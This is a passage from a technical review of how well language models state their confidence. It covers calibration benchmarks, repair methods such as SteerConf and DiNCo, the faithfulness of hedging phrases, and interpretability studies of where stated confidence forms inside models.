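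Some changes to the rest of the prompt matter much more than others. In Dai and Wang's test, telling GPT-5.2 to act as a well-calibrated forecaster made almost no difference, and swapping the labels at the ends of the scale lowered the ratio only slightly. Telling the model outright to state low numbers has a large effect, which one of the repairs below uses.

### Leading models in 2026

The best-known test that asks for stated confidence is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Scale AI, one of its organizers, reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging. Large gaps therefore count for more than they do in ECE, so the two measures are not directly comparable. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's results as of 18 February 2026, in percentage points:

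| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 |

These are very large errors. A model with Gemini's accuracy would get an error of 50 by stating 96% for every answer.

However, part of the error comes from the exam itself, because some of its questions and official answers were faulty. *HLE-Verified* (2026) retested models on a corrected version. Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 56 to 49 on the full set and from 74 to 45 on the questions that had needed revision, while its accuracy on the revised questions rose from 19% to 49%. Much of the apparent overconfidence on those questions came from marking right answers wrong. Models released since February answer far more of the exam correctly, so these figures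 don't indicate how well the newest models are calibrated.

Results on other tests depend heavily on the task. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models in July. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the Brier score for guessing among four options and always stating 25%. On questions that nobody could know the answer to, models tended to state 25% even when they were right much more often, a rare case of underconfidence.

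*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions about future research. All six models tested were overconfident when they predicted dates or answered yes-or-no questions.

Models released in the summer show signs of improvement. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared average stated confidence with accuracy. Most of the models tested in June were overconfident, Llama 4 Maverick by 29 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, the gap was 0.1 points. But in an average, overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others, and even the best July model was only 12.4 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

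Models are still overconfident on harder tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question-answering agents from six laboratories, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the test version with buried evidence, the agents gave 167 wrong answers, stating a confidence of about 80 or more for 120 of them and below 50 for only 15. In November, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra about 100 conjectures in geometric analysis. The model greatly overestimated its ability to resolve them, but its confidence was still useful for choosing which ones to try first.

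### Averaging over repeated requests

The simplest repair is to ask the same question several times and combine the replies. Xiong and colleagues did this with a weighted vote. If the model gives answers $y_1, \dots, y_M$ with stated confidences $c_1, \dots, c_M$, the score for an answer $y$ is

$$C(y) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, y_i = y} c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i}$$

Suppose five requests produce "the Tay" with confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and "the Spey" with 0.8 and 0.6. The Tay's confidences sum to 2.6 out of a total of 4.0, so its score is 0.65, slightly above the 0.6 it would get from counting votes alone.

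The stated confidences affect the score only when the answers differ. If all five replies name the Tay, the confidences cancel and the score is 1, even if each reply came with a confidence of only 0.5. This may be why the results were erratic. With GPT-4, the weighted vote had a higher AUROC than plain agreement on five of six datasets, but on GSM8K its AUROC was 0.410, compared with 0.844 for plain agreement, and the two methods had the same average.

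Xiong and colleagues also tried using only the order of the guesses, without the numbers. They asked for several guesses in each of five requests and fitted one probability per answer, so that the chance of listing answer $u$ before answer $v$ is $P(u)/(P(u)+P(v))$. If the Tay and the Spey are the only candidates and the Tay comes first in four of the five lists, the Tay gets 0.8. GPT-4's average ECE was 0.069 with this method and 0.120 with plain agreement.

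Wang and colleagues later combined weighted votes with newer prompts and sampled up to 16 replies per question on MMLU-Pro. Weighting each vote by a single stated confidence did about as well as counting votes. Weighting by the confidences from two guesses or from a full distribution over the answers gave a better Brier score, and the full distribution needed fewer replies. Repeated sampling therefore helps most when each reply already considers the alternative answers.

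### Pushing the number up and down

In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) ask each question five times, varying the instructions from very cautious to very confident instead of repeating the same prompt. The most cautious prompt tells the model to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers", and the most confident one tells it to do the opposite. They expect a well-supported answer and its stated confidence to stay the same across the prompts.

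The software then calculates three things:

1. The mean $\mu$ of the five stated confidences.
2. The share $a$ of the five replies that give the most common answer.
3. A consistency factor, $1/(1+\sigma/\mu)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the five confidences. It equals 1 if all five are the same.

The final score is the product of the mean confidence, the share of replies that agree, and the consistency factor. Suppose five replies have confidences of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, and four of them give the answer "the Tay". The mean is 0.8, the share is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.179, which makes the consistency factor 0.817. The score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.817, or about 0.52.

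On seven datasets, with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the steering method cut GPT-3.5's average ECE from 0.298 to 0.127 and GPT-4's from 0.107 to 0.072. It also raised GPT-4's average AUROC from 0.655 to 0.811. On five of the datasets, Llama 3's average AUROC was 0.745 with steering, compared with 0.652 from sending an identical prompt five times.

Most of the useful effect seems to come from the very cautious prompt. In GPT-3.5 without step-by-step reasoning, that prompt lowered average confidence by 15 to 26 points, depending on the dataset. The mildly cautious prompt lowered it by less than 2 points. The mildly confident prompt, which should have raised confidence, lowered it slightly on all seven datasets.

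Two of the three factors can only reduce the score, so the method assumes that the model is overconfident. When the model isn't, the correction overshoots. Llama 3's ECE on GSM8K was already 0.050 with step-by-step reasoning, and SteerConf raised it to 0.078. This is a reason to retest the method before using it on a newer model that is close to calibrated.

SteerConf also chooses its final answer in an unusual way, using the calibrated score to pick one of the five replies. This lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 64.9% to 61.4%. Taking the most common answer instead is better for most purposes, since it raised accuracy to 66.8% and left the ECE almost unchanged, at 0.129 compared with 0.126.

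### Dividing by the confidence in rival answers

Wang and Stengel-Eskin trace some overconfidence to what they call suggestibility. When a model has little information about a claim, the claim's presence in the prompt can raise the model's confidence in it. In their example, a model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% to a birth year of 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to 1990. He can't have been born in both years, so the total of 120% shows that the estimates are guesses.

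Their method, DiNCo, uses that total to correct the score. The model first answers the question and produces some rival answers. It then states its confidence in each one in a separate request. The separation is essential, because a model that sees all the candidates together can make the numbers add up to 1 by simple arithmetic, which hides the inconsistency. The software divides the confidence in the main answer, $f(c_0)$, by the total:

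$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\!\left(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} w(c)\, f(c)\right)}$$

Suppose the model gives the Tay 0.9 and its one incompatible rival, the Spey, 0.6. The total is 1.5, so the Tay's score falls to 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. If the confidences were 0.5 and 0.2, the total would be 0.7. Because this is below 1, the software would divide by 1 instead and leave the Tay's score at 0.5. Without this rule, a doubtful answer's score would rise merely because the model had not produced a good rival.

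The weight $w(c)$ prevents double counting. A small separate model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, compares the candidates. If the list contains both "the Spey" and "the River Spey", each gets a weight of one half, and the total stays at 1.5. "The river that flows through Perth" gets a weight near zero because it describes the Tay, which doesn't contradict the main answer. Removing the weights raised the normalized score's ECE from 0.171 to 0.358 for Qwen3 8B on trivia questions.

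Finally, DiNCo averages the normalized score with the share of sampled answers that agree with the main one. If four of five sampled answers are "the Tay", the final score is the average of 0.6 and 0.8, or 0.7. These scores are much less saturated than stated confidence tends to be. For Qwen3 8B, DiNCo gave different scores to the two questions in 99.8% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for agreement among ten samples.

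The correction works only if the model also gives substantial confidence to rival answers. In a preliminary test on 1,000 trivia questions, the total confidence tended to be higher when Qwen3 8B was wrong. But a model with a firm misconception would give its wrong answer 0.9 and every rival close to zero, so dividing by the total would barely change the score.

How much DiNCo helps also depends on access to token probabilities, which it can use to find rivals and to measure confidence in them. The table shows SimpleQA results for DiNCo and for agreement, each with a budget of ten.

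| Method | GPT-4.1 ECE | GPT-4.1 AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| DiNCo, text only | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |
| DiNCo, with token probabilities | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |

With text alone, DiNCo was better calibrated than agreement but worse at ranking, so plain agreement is the better choice for deciding which answers to check.

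## Reading hedges such as "probably" and "I think"

Few people ask a chatbot for a percentage, so doubt in an ordinary answer usually appears as a hedge, as in "I think it's likely the Tay, but I'm not certain". A person can understand this easily, but software that compares answers with a cut-off, or a researcher computing a calibration error, first has to turn the wording into a number.

### From a phrase to a number

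The simplest way to read hedges is to look them up in a fixed table of probabilities. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses a table of nine phrases, based on a meta-analysis of how people translate such words into probabilities. "Possible" stands for 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70, "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90 and "certain" for anything higher. For the sentence about the Tay, a program would look up "likely" and take the middle of its range, about 0.63. It would ignore "I think" because the table doesn't include it, and "probably" is missing too. A program that doesn't check for negation would also match "certain" despite the "not" in front of it.

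A mapping fitted on labelled examples can score whole sentences. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* builds one from 560 hedged answers, 80 in each of seven languages. Native speakers read each answer and gave the lowest and highest chance of being right that it seemed to convey. For each answer, the researchers fitted a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to put as much probability as possible inside the speakers' ranges. To score a new sentence, the software finds the seven labelled answers with the most similar wording and averages their scores, giving closer matches more weight. The weights come from the temperature formula for token probabilities, with similarities in place of the raw token scores and a temperature of 0.03.

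If the Tay sentence had only three matches, with similarities of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90 and scores of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70, the weights would be 0.59, 0.30 and 0.11, and the sentence would score 0.58. On held-out labelled answers, this lookup was off by 0.075 on average. A fine-tuned text encoder was off by 0.152 and a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B by 0.183, probably because 560 examples are too few to train either well.

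The other option is to have a second language model judge how decisive the answer sounds. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) define decisiveness as the probability that a reader would assign to a claim from the wording alone. They prompt the judge to extract each claim and score it from 0 to 1, and they include some scored examples in the prompt. In these examples, an answer that begins "I think" gets 0.8, and one that gives two episodes of a television series as possibilities gets 0.5. For the Tay sentence, a judge might weigh "I think", "likely" and "not certain" together and give 0.55.

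Judges can score any wording, but their scores depend heavily on the prompt and the model. Yona and colleagues (2024) found that their judge generally agreed with survey data on how people read hedges. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the check by adding hedges to 300 answers. With the 2024 set-up, the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings was only 0.210. A new prompt and a different judge raised it to 0.665. Decisiveness scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

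### Matching the facts or matching the model

Once hedges are converted to numbers, researchers can test them against accuracy like any other confidence score. If answers with "likely" are right about 63% of the time, "likely" is well calibrated under the fixed table. Yona and colleagues instead ask whether a hedge is faithful, meaning it matches how consistently the model gives the same answer.

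A hedge can be faithful, meaning that it reflects how consistently the model gives an answer, without reflecting how likely that answer is to be correct. Suppose a model has learned a false claim from its training data and repeats it every time someone asks. A faithful answer would have no hedge, because the model always gives the same answer, but an answer that matched the facts would need a strong one. Or a model might name the Tay in 12 runs out of 20 and the Spey in 8. A hedge that conveys 60% confidence in the Tay is then faithful, even if the model is right on 90% of the questions where its answers are split this way.

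Yona and colleagues prefer faithfulness partly because it is achievable. If a model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, its hedges could match its accuracy only if it hedged every answer equally, which would help nobody. But it can in principle always use its own inconsistency to decide how much to hedge.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that hedging doubtful answers is more useful than withholding them, because users still get the correct ones. They simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has well-calibrated confidence with an AUROC of 0.71, which they consider typical for factual questions. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%.

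This is a good reason to hedge rather than withhold an answer when the user can check it. But hedging leaves the checking to the user, and a faithful model still states its consistent mistakes with full confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias accept this, calling such errors "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix. These are the most dangerous errors for someone asking about a drug dose.

### Scoring faithfulness

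Yona and colleagues turn the idea into a score. For a response with $n$ claims $A_1, \dots, A_n$,

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_i) - \mathrm{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

Here $\mathrm{dec}$ is the judge's decisiveness score. To get $\mathrm{conf}$, the researchers ask the question 20 more times and take the share of new answers that don't contradict the claim. In the example with 12 runs for the Tay and 8 for the Spey, confidence is 0.6. "I think it's the Tay" has a decisiveness of 0.8, which gives a faithfulness of 0.8. The unhedged answer "The Tay" has a decisiveness of 1, which gives a faithfulness of 0.6.

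A simple average of $F$ would give too high a score to a model that never hedges and seldom changes its answer. With an average confidence of 0.9, such a model would score 0.9. The researchers therefore sort the answers into ten bands by confidence and weight the bands equally, which gives a measure they call conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that never hedges has a cMFG of about 0.5.

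They tested five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain helped a little. Even the best score, 0.70 for Gemini Ultra on PopQA (a set of questions about often obscure people and works), showed only a weak link between decisiveness and confidence.

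Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets in 2025. Average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54 without a request to hedge, and rose to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of five prompts for each dataset. The exact wording of the request made little difference.

The MetaFaith method uses a system prompt that describes the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and lists some hedges it could use. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a simple request to hedge and 0.75 with MetaFaith. It scored 0.68 to 0.69 with a prompt that included the hedges but not the description, so the list accounted for about two-thirds of the gain.

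Eikema and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions, used the table to give each answer a hedge that matched its agreement with the others, and fine-tuned the model on the results. The method doesn't need labels for which answers are right. OLMo 2 13B, an open model, rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA and did almost as well on two other datasets. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Some of the hedges sound odd. For example, the model presents its best guess as "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director", which most readers would take as a denial.

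These gains are less impressive than they look. The papers treat 0.5 as the score for hedging that has nothing to do with confidence, but this is true of a model that never hedges and not of one that hedges everything. If answers fill all ten bands and every answer has the same decisiveness $c$, the expected score is

$$1 - \frac{c^2 + (1-c)^2}{2}$$

The first three rows of the table come from this formula, and the others are results on PopQA.

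| Hedging | cMFG |
|---|---|
| No hedges | 0.50 |
| "I think" (0.8) on every answer | 0.66 |
| A fifty-fifty hedge on every answer | 0.75 |
| Gemini Ultra, asked to hedge | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini with MetaFaith | 0.75 |
| OLMo 2 13B, fine-tuned | 0.78 |

A model could therefore match MetaFaith's 0.75 by attaching the same hedge to every answer, and users couldn't tell which answers to doubt. Correlation is a better check. Before applying MetaFaith, Liu and colleagues found that the correlation across datasets between average decisiveness and average confidence was between −0.22 and 0.23 for 14 of the 16 models. The evidence for the fine-tuned models is stronger than their scores alone suggest, because their training ties each hedge to agreement and their sample answers use different hedges for different questions.

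Liu and colleagues report that two methods for matching confidence to accuracy damage faithfulness, with scores as low as 0.10. This claim needs care for the same reason. Even the worst possible hedging scores about 0.25 when answers fill all ten bands, so some bands must have been empty.

Yona, Geva and Matias put current models at 0.5 to 0.7 as of May 2026.

### Judging a model by its own usage

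These tests may be unfair because they assume that a model should use hedges as people do. If a model wrote "perhaps" only when it gave the same answer 90% of the time, an operator could learn this unusual usage and adjust for it.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for such private meanings in 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the model's consistency over all the sentences containing it, then checked how well this average predicted consistency in new sentences with the same hedge.

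Mapping hedges to scores worked fairly well within a single dataset, with average errors of 0.08 to 0.16. Moving to a different dataset raised the error for every model, from 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Different hedges also had similar average consistency, although consistency ranged from 0 to 1. An operator who wants to use a model's hedges as scores should therefore fit the mapping on their own task and shouldn't expect it to make fine distinctions.

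Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of this agreement came from counting "no hedge" as one of the phrases. When Liu and Cohan left it out, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. For these models, whether an answer has a hedge at all is a more dependable signal than which hedge it has.

### How people read the answers

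Users see only the text, and they tend to trust it too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States questions with explanations written by a language model, and asked how likely the model's answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of the models' internal confidence, measured from token probabilities. This made the questions unusually hard, and GPT-3.5 got 55% of them right, PaLM 2 got 50%, and GPT-4o mini got 63%.

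In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' unaltered explanations. They overestimated the models' accuracy, and their judgments separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did.

The other 179 people read explanations rewritten in three lengths and worded to convey low, medium or high confidence. Both length and wording affected their trust. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

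This is the best evidence here that users can make good use of hedges, but the researchers chose the hedges based on token probabilities. Hedges that a model produces unprompted might not help as much, and the work on faithfulness suggests that they wouldn't.

Readers also disagree about what hedges mean. The native speakers in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* gave ranges that were between 22 and 29 percentage points wide on average, depending on the language. For 11% of the expressions, including "I guess d" (where d is the letter of an answer), their ranges split into groups with a gap between them.

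### How models read probability words

Models now read each other's hedges, as judges or as parts of larger systems, so how they interpret the words matters too. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions, then compared the replies with averages from 20 older studies of people.

The models put the words in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other words, the models' numbers were generally higher. The widest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for models and 37 for people. People also disagree with each other most about this word, with some putting it near zero and others near 50. The models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, which is closer to 100 than people's total of 85.

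Petridis and colleagues conclude that users will tend to read a model's hedges as lower probabilities than the model's estimates. A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely", for example, may imagine a smaller risk than the model estimated. They found borderline evidence that the gap is about two points larger for negative words such as "unlikely".

This conclusion holds only if models choose words the same way they read them. To test this, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked what number the word stood for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano. Always replying "50" would give an average difference of 25. A small, cheap model may therefore be a poor choice for judging hedges.

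### Seven languages

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, from November 2026, covers English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values than most other groups to the least confident expressions, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most confident ones. These differences may come partly from the expressions themselves, because GPT-5 mini wrote a separate set for each language, and the Italian phrases may be stronger than the German ones. Either way, a table of values for English expressions would be wrong for some expressions in other languages.

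The researchers also used their mapping to compare hedges with other sources of confidence. They gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. From best to worst calibrated, the overall ranking was:

1. The token probability of the chosen letter.
2. Agreement among ten sampled answers.
3. Hedges.
4. Stated numbers.

Asking for a hedge can also make the answer letter's token probability, the better signal, less well calibrated. Its average ECE was 0.11 when the models answered with a letter alone, and 0.28 when they saw five examples and wrote a hedge along with the answer.

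The ranking applies mainly to multiple choice, where token probabilities perform best. In a smaller test without answer options, hedges had a lower ECE than average token probability (0.490 versus 0.537), but both errors are too large for either score to be usable without recalibration. Stated numbers may have ranked last partly because of the prompt, which asked for an answer with a single percentage and no explanation. A similar format did worst on most of Wang and colleagues' tests. Broader comparisons also disagree. Hedges ranked first in one that covered 80 models, but last among word-based methods in one that covered 24 methods.

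Calibration was best in English, and significantly better than in every other language except French, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. An operator who has tested a model's hedges in English therefore can't assume they work equally well in Hindi.

### When hedges are worth using

Hedges take little computation to produce because they come with the answer, and the reader needs no extra software. Good hedges take more work. Eikema and colleagues needed 15 hours on a high-end graphics processor to prepare the training data and about 2.5 hours to fine-tune each model, although the tuned model then hedges without extra computation. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method for rewriting finished answers so that their hedges express a calibrated confidence score. The most reliable score it tested comes from repeated sampling, which removes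 the computational saving. Using a judge to turn hedges back into numbers also requires another model call.

A more serious objection is that hedging may be only a style. Yona, Geva and Matias warn that a model could learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure, regardless of its own uncertainty. Such a model might do well on a test full of obscure questions but sound confident on familiar topics even when it is uncertain. Developers also have a commercial reason to train hedges away if users prefer decisive answers. Yona, Geva and Matias reply that a hedge can be limited to the doubtful part of an answer, such as one date or one line of code, where it is less of a nuisance and shows the user what to check. A single percentage for the whole answer doesn't show which part is doubtful.

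Hedges are a poor way to decide automatically which answers to release when a numerical score is available, because the phrases indicate similar levels of confidence and their meanings vary between tasks. They make more sense as the last step, to put an already tested score into words for the user.

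## What stated confidence measures inside the model

Readers take a model's "90%" as an estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. The number may measure something else, and each possibility predicts something different.

| What the number might report | What experiments should then find |
|---|---|
| The token probabilities behind the answer | These probabilities largely determine the stated number |
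| A separate estimate of correctness | The number carries information about errors that the token probabilities lack |
| An impression of the written text | Another model can recover the number from the same text |
| Readiness to stand by the answer | The number predicts whether the model will later withhold the answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right |

The accounts overlap, and one number could mix several of them.

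### A second model reads the reasoning

Podolak and Verma (2025) asked in *Read Your Own Mind* whether a model can read its confidence from an internal state or must first explore the possible answers in writing. They gave 270 factual and mathematical questions to DeepSeek R1-32B, a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. To make it reason longer, they added "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

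Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. A few hundred tokens of reasoning raised this to 0.80, while accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. On factual questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but left accuracy almost unchanged.

Podolak and Verma then gave DeepSeek's reasoning to GPT-4o mini, which listed the answers mentioned in it and predicted which one DeepSeek would choose. They measured GPT-4o mini's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its prediction over the list. When it read about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, its uncertainty detected DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. They conclude that the model has no directly accessible sense of its uncertainty and that its stated confidence summarizes the alternatives in the text.

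That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. The two scores were about equally good, but their rank correlation was only 0.57. The prompt that built the list also told GPT-4o mini to include the correct answer. This could add a rival on exactly the questions that DeepSeek got wrong and so overstate the reader's ability. DeepSeek's instructions told it to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned. A remark such as "I'm pretty confident about that" gives the reader a clue, but it may come from an internal signal.

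Other tests of outside observers have given mixed results. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict which of their own and each other's MMLU answers were right. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, which suggests that the judge's strength matters more than self-knowledge.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, point out that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge, because models tend to get the same questions right. They used linear probes to predict whether a model's answer would be right. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text, with weights fitted on labelled examples. On ordinary test sets, probes on a model's own activations mostly did no better than probes on another model's. But on about 80% of the factual questions,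 the models were both right or both wrong. On the rest, probes on a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%. In mathematics they had no advantage, even on questions where only one model was right. Models therefore seem to have a little private information about what they can recall, and a test on an ordinary mix of questions, like the one with DeepSeek, would mostly miss it.

### When the model forms its confidence

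*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines the network's internal workings, mainly in Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer and a line break, followed by instructions to choose one of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A language model processes text from left to right, so at the line break it has read nothing to indicate that it will be asked for its confidence. If the model computes its confidence only after reading the request, there should be no confidence signal at the line break to manipulate.

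One of their tools was steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations as it runs and checking whether the output changes. They computed the direction by subtracting the average activations for "No chance" answers from the average for "Almost certain" answers. The table compares the line break with the token right after it.

| Intervention | At the line break | At the next token |
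|---|---|---|
| Steer towards high or low confidence | Stated confidence rises or falls | No effect |
| Scramble the answer, then restore the activations at one position | Recovers 24.3% of the lost confidence | Recovers nothing (−1.4%) |
| Replace the activations with an average | Partly disrupts the stated confidence | No effect |
| Swap in activations from a question with the opposite confidence | Stated confidence moves towards that question's | No effect |

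Steering at the line break worked best in layers 21 to 25 of the network's 62. Steering at the last token of the prompt, just before the model states its confidence, worked best in layers 30 to 35. This order is consistent with the model storing a signal first and retrieving it later.

To trace the route, the researchers blocked some token positions from drawing information from others. Cutting the last token off from the question and answer changed about 10% of the replies, no more than a control did. In a shorter prompt, cutting the last token off from the line break changed about 21%. In the full prompt, the same cut had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or so tokens of instructions in between. Cutting every later token off from the line break changed 20% of the replies.

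The model therefore seems to form its confidence after it has an answer but before anyone asks how confident it is. Steering had no effect just before the answer or at its first token, but it did have an effect at the last token. This fits better with confidence being an assessment of the finished answer than a by-product of choosing it. However, restoring the line break recovered only a quarter of the lost confidence, and Kumaran and colleagues describe storage as the dominant route, not the only one.

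In the reasoning model Magistral Small, restoring or swapping the activations at the line break also shifted confidence, but replacing them with an average did not. Probes showed that information about confidence built up over the written reasoning and peaked at its end, so the model could still retrieve it from there after the replacement. This partly supports Podolak and Verma, since the text carries much of the information about confidence in a reasoning model.

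Most of the stored signal is something other than token probability. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%, which Kumaran and colleagues interpret as a richer evaluation of the answer's quality. But the stated confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

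Some of the inflation may arise later in the network. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers that two 3-billion-parameter models gave with high stated confidence. They looked for parts of the network that favoured high numbers over low ones at the last token of the prompt. A small set in the middle and late layers accounted for most of this preference. Removing 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74 to 79% of it. Steering the ten most important components cut Qwen2.5 3B's ECE on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111.

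This is compatible with storage at the line break, because the model could assess the answer there and inflate the number when writing it. Zhao and colleagues altered these components only at the last token, so their result doesn't show where the assessment began.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked why stated confidence differs from accuracy if the model has information about both. Using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5 7B, the accuracy probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, although the probe used only activations from before the model began its answer.

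The two probes relied on nearly unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. This is weak evidence on its own, because unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to right angles. In a stronger check, the probe for stated confidence kept 96 to 99% of its explanatory power after ten directions that predicted accuracy were removed.

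Measurements along two directions at right angles can still be correlated. Height and weight, for example, are plotted on axes at right angles, yet taller people tend to be heavier. Similarly, a model's activations can shift along both directions on the same questions, and Miao and Ungar found correlations of up to 0.40 between the two sets of directions. Their result is therefore consistent with most studies' finding that stated confidence is somewhat informative.

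The paper also reports a "reasoning contamination effect". When the prompt asked only for confidence, the directions separating high from low confidence and high from low accuracy had a cosine similarity as high as 0.26. When it asked for both confidence and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. The name is misleading because the combined prompt asked for the number first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The request for both tasks must have caused the change. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the DeepSeek experiment, where the model reasoned before giving the number and the reasoning helped.

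Finally, they used the accuracy probe to set a target confidence for each question and steered the stated confidence towards it. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B. But all the information about accuracy came from the probe, so an operator who can read the activations could report the probe's estimate directly, without steering the model.

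### Standing by an answer

In June 2026, the first author of the storage study proposed a different interpretation of the stored signal. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and then, in a separate request, state their confidence. A third request showed each model its answer and asked whether to give it to the user or abstain. For each confidence score, Kumaran calculated

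$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

A positive gap means that the score predicts the model's decision better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

The gap averaged +0.16 for stated confidence over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and format. It averaged +0.015, indistinguishable from zero, for calibrated token probabilities in the four models that answered without reasoning. In these models, token probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. The standard abstention prompt included an instruction to be cautious, but the pattern was the same with a neutral prompt.

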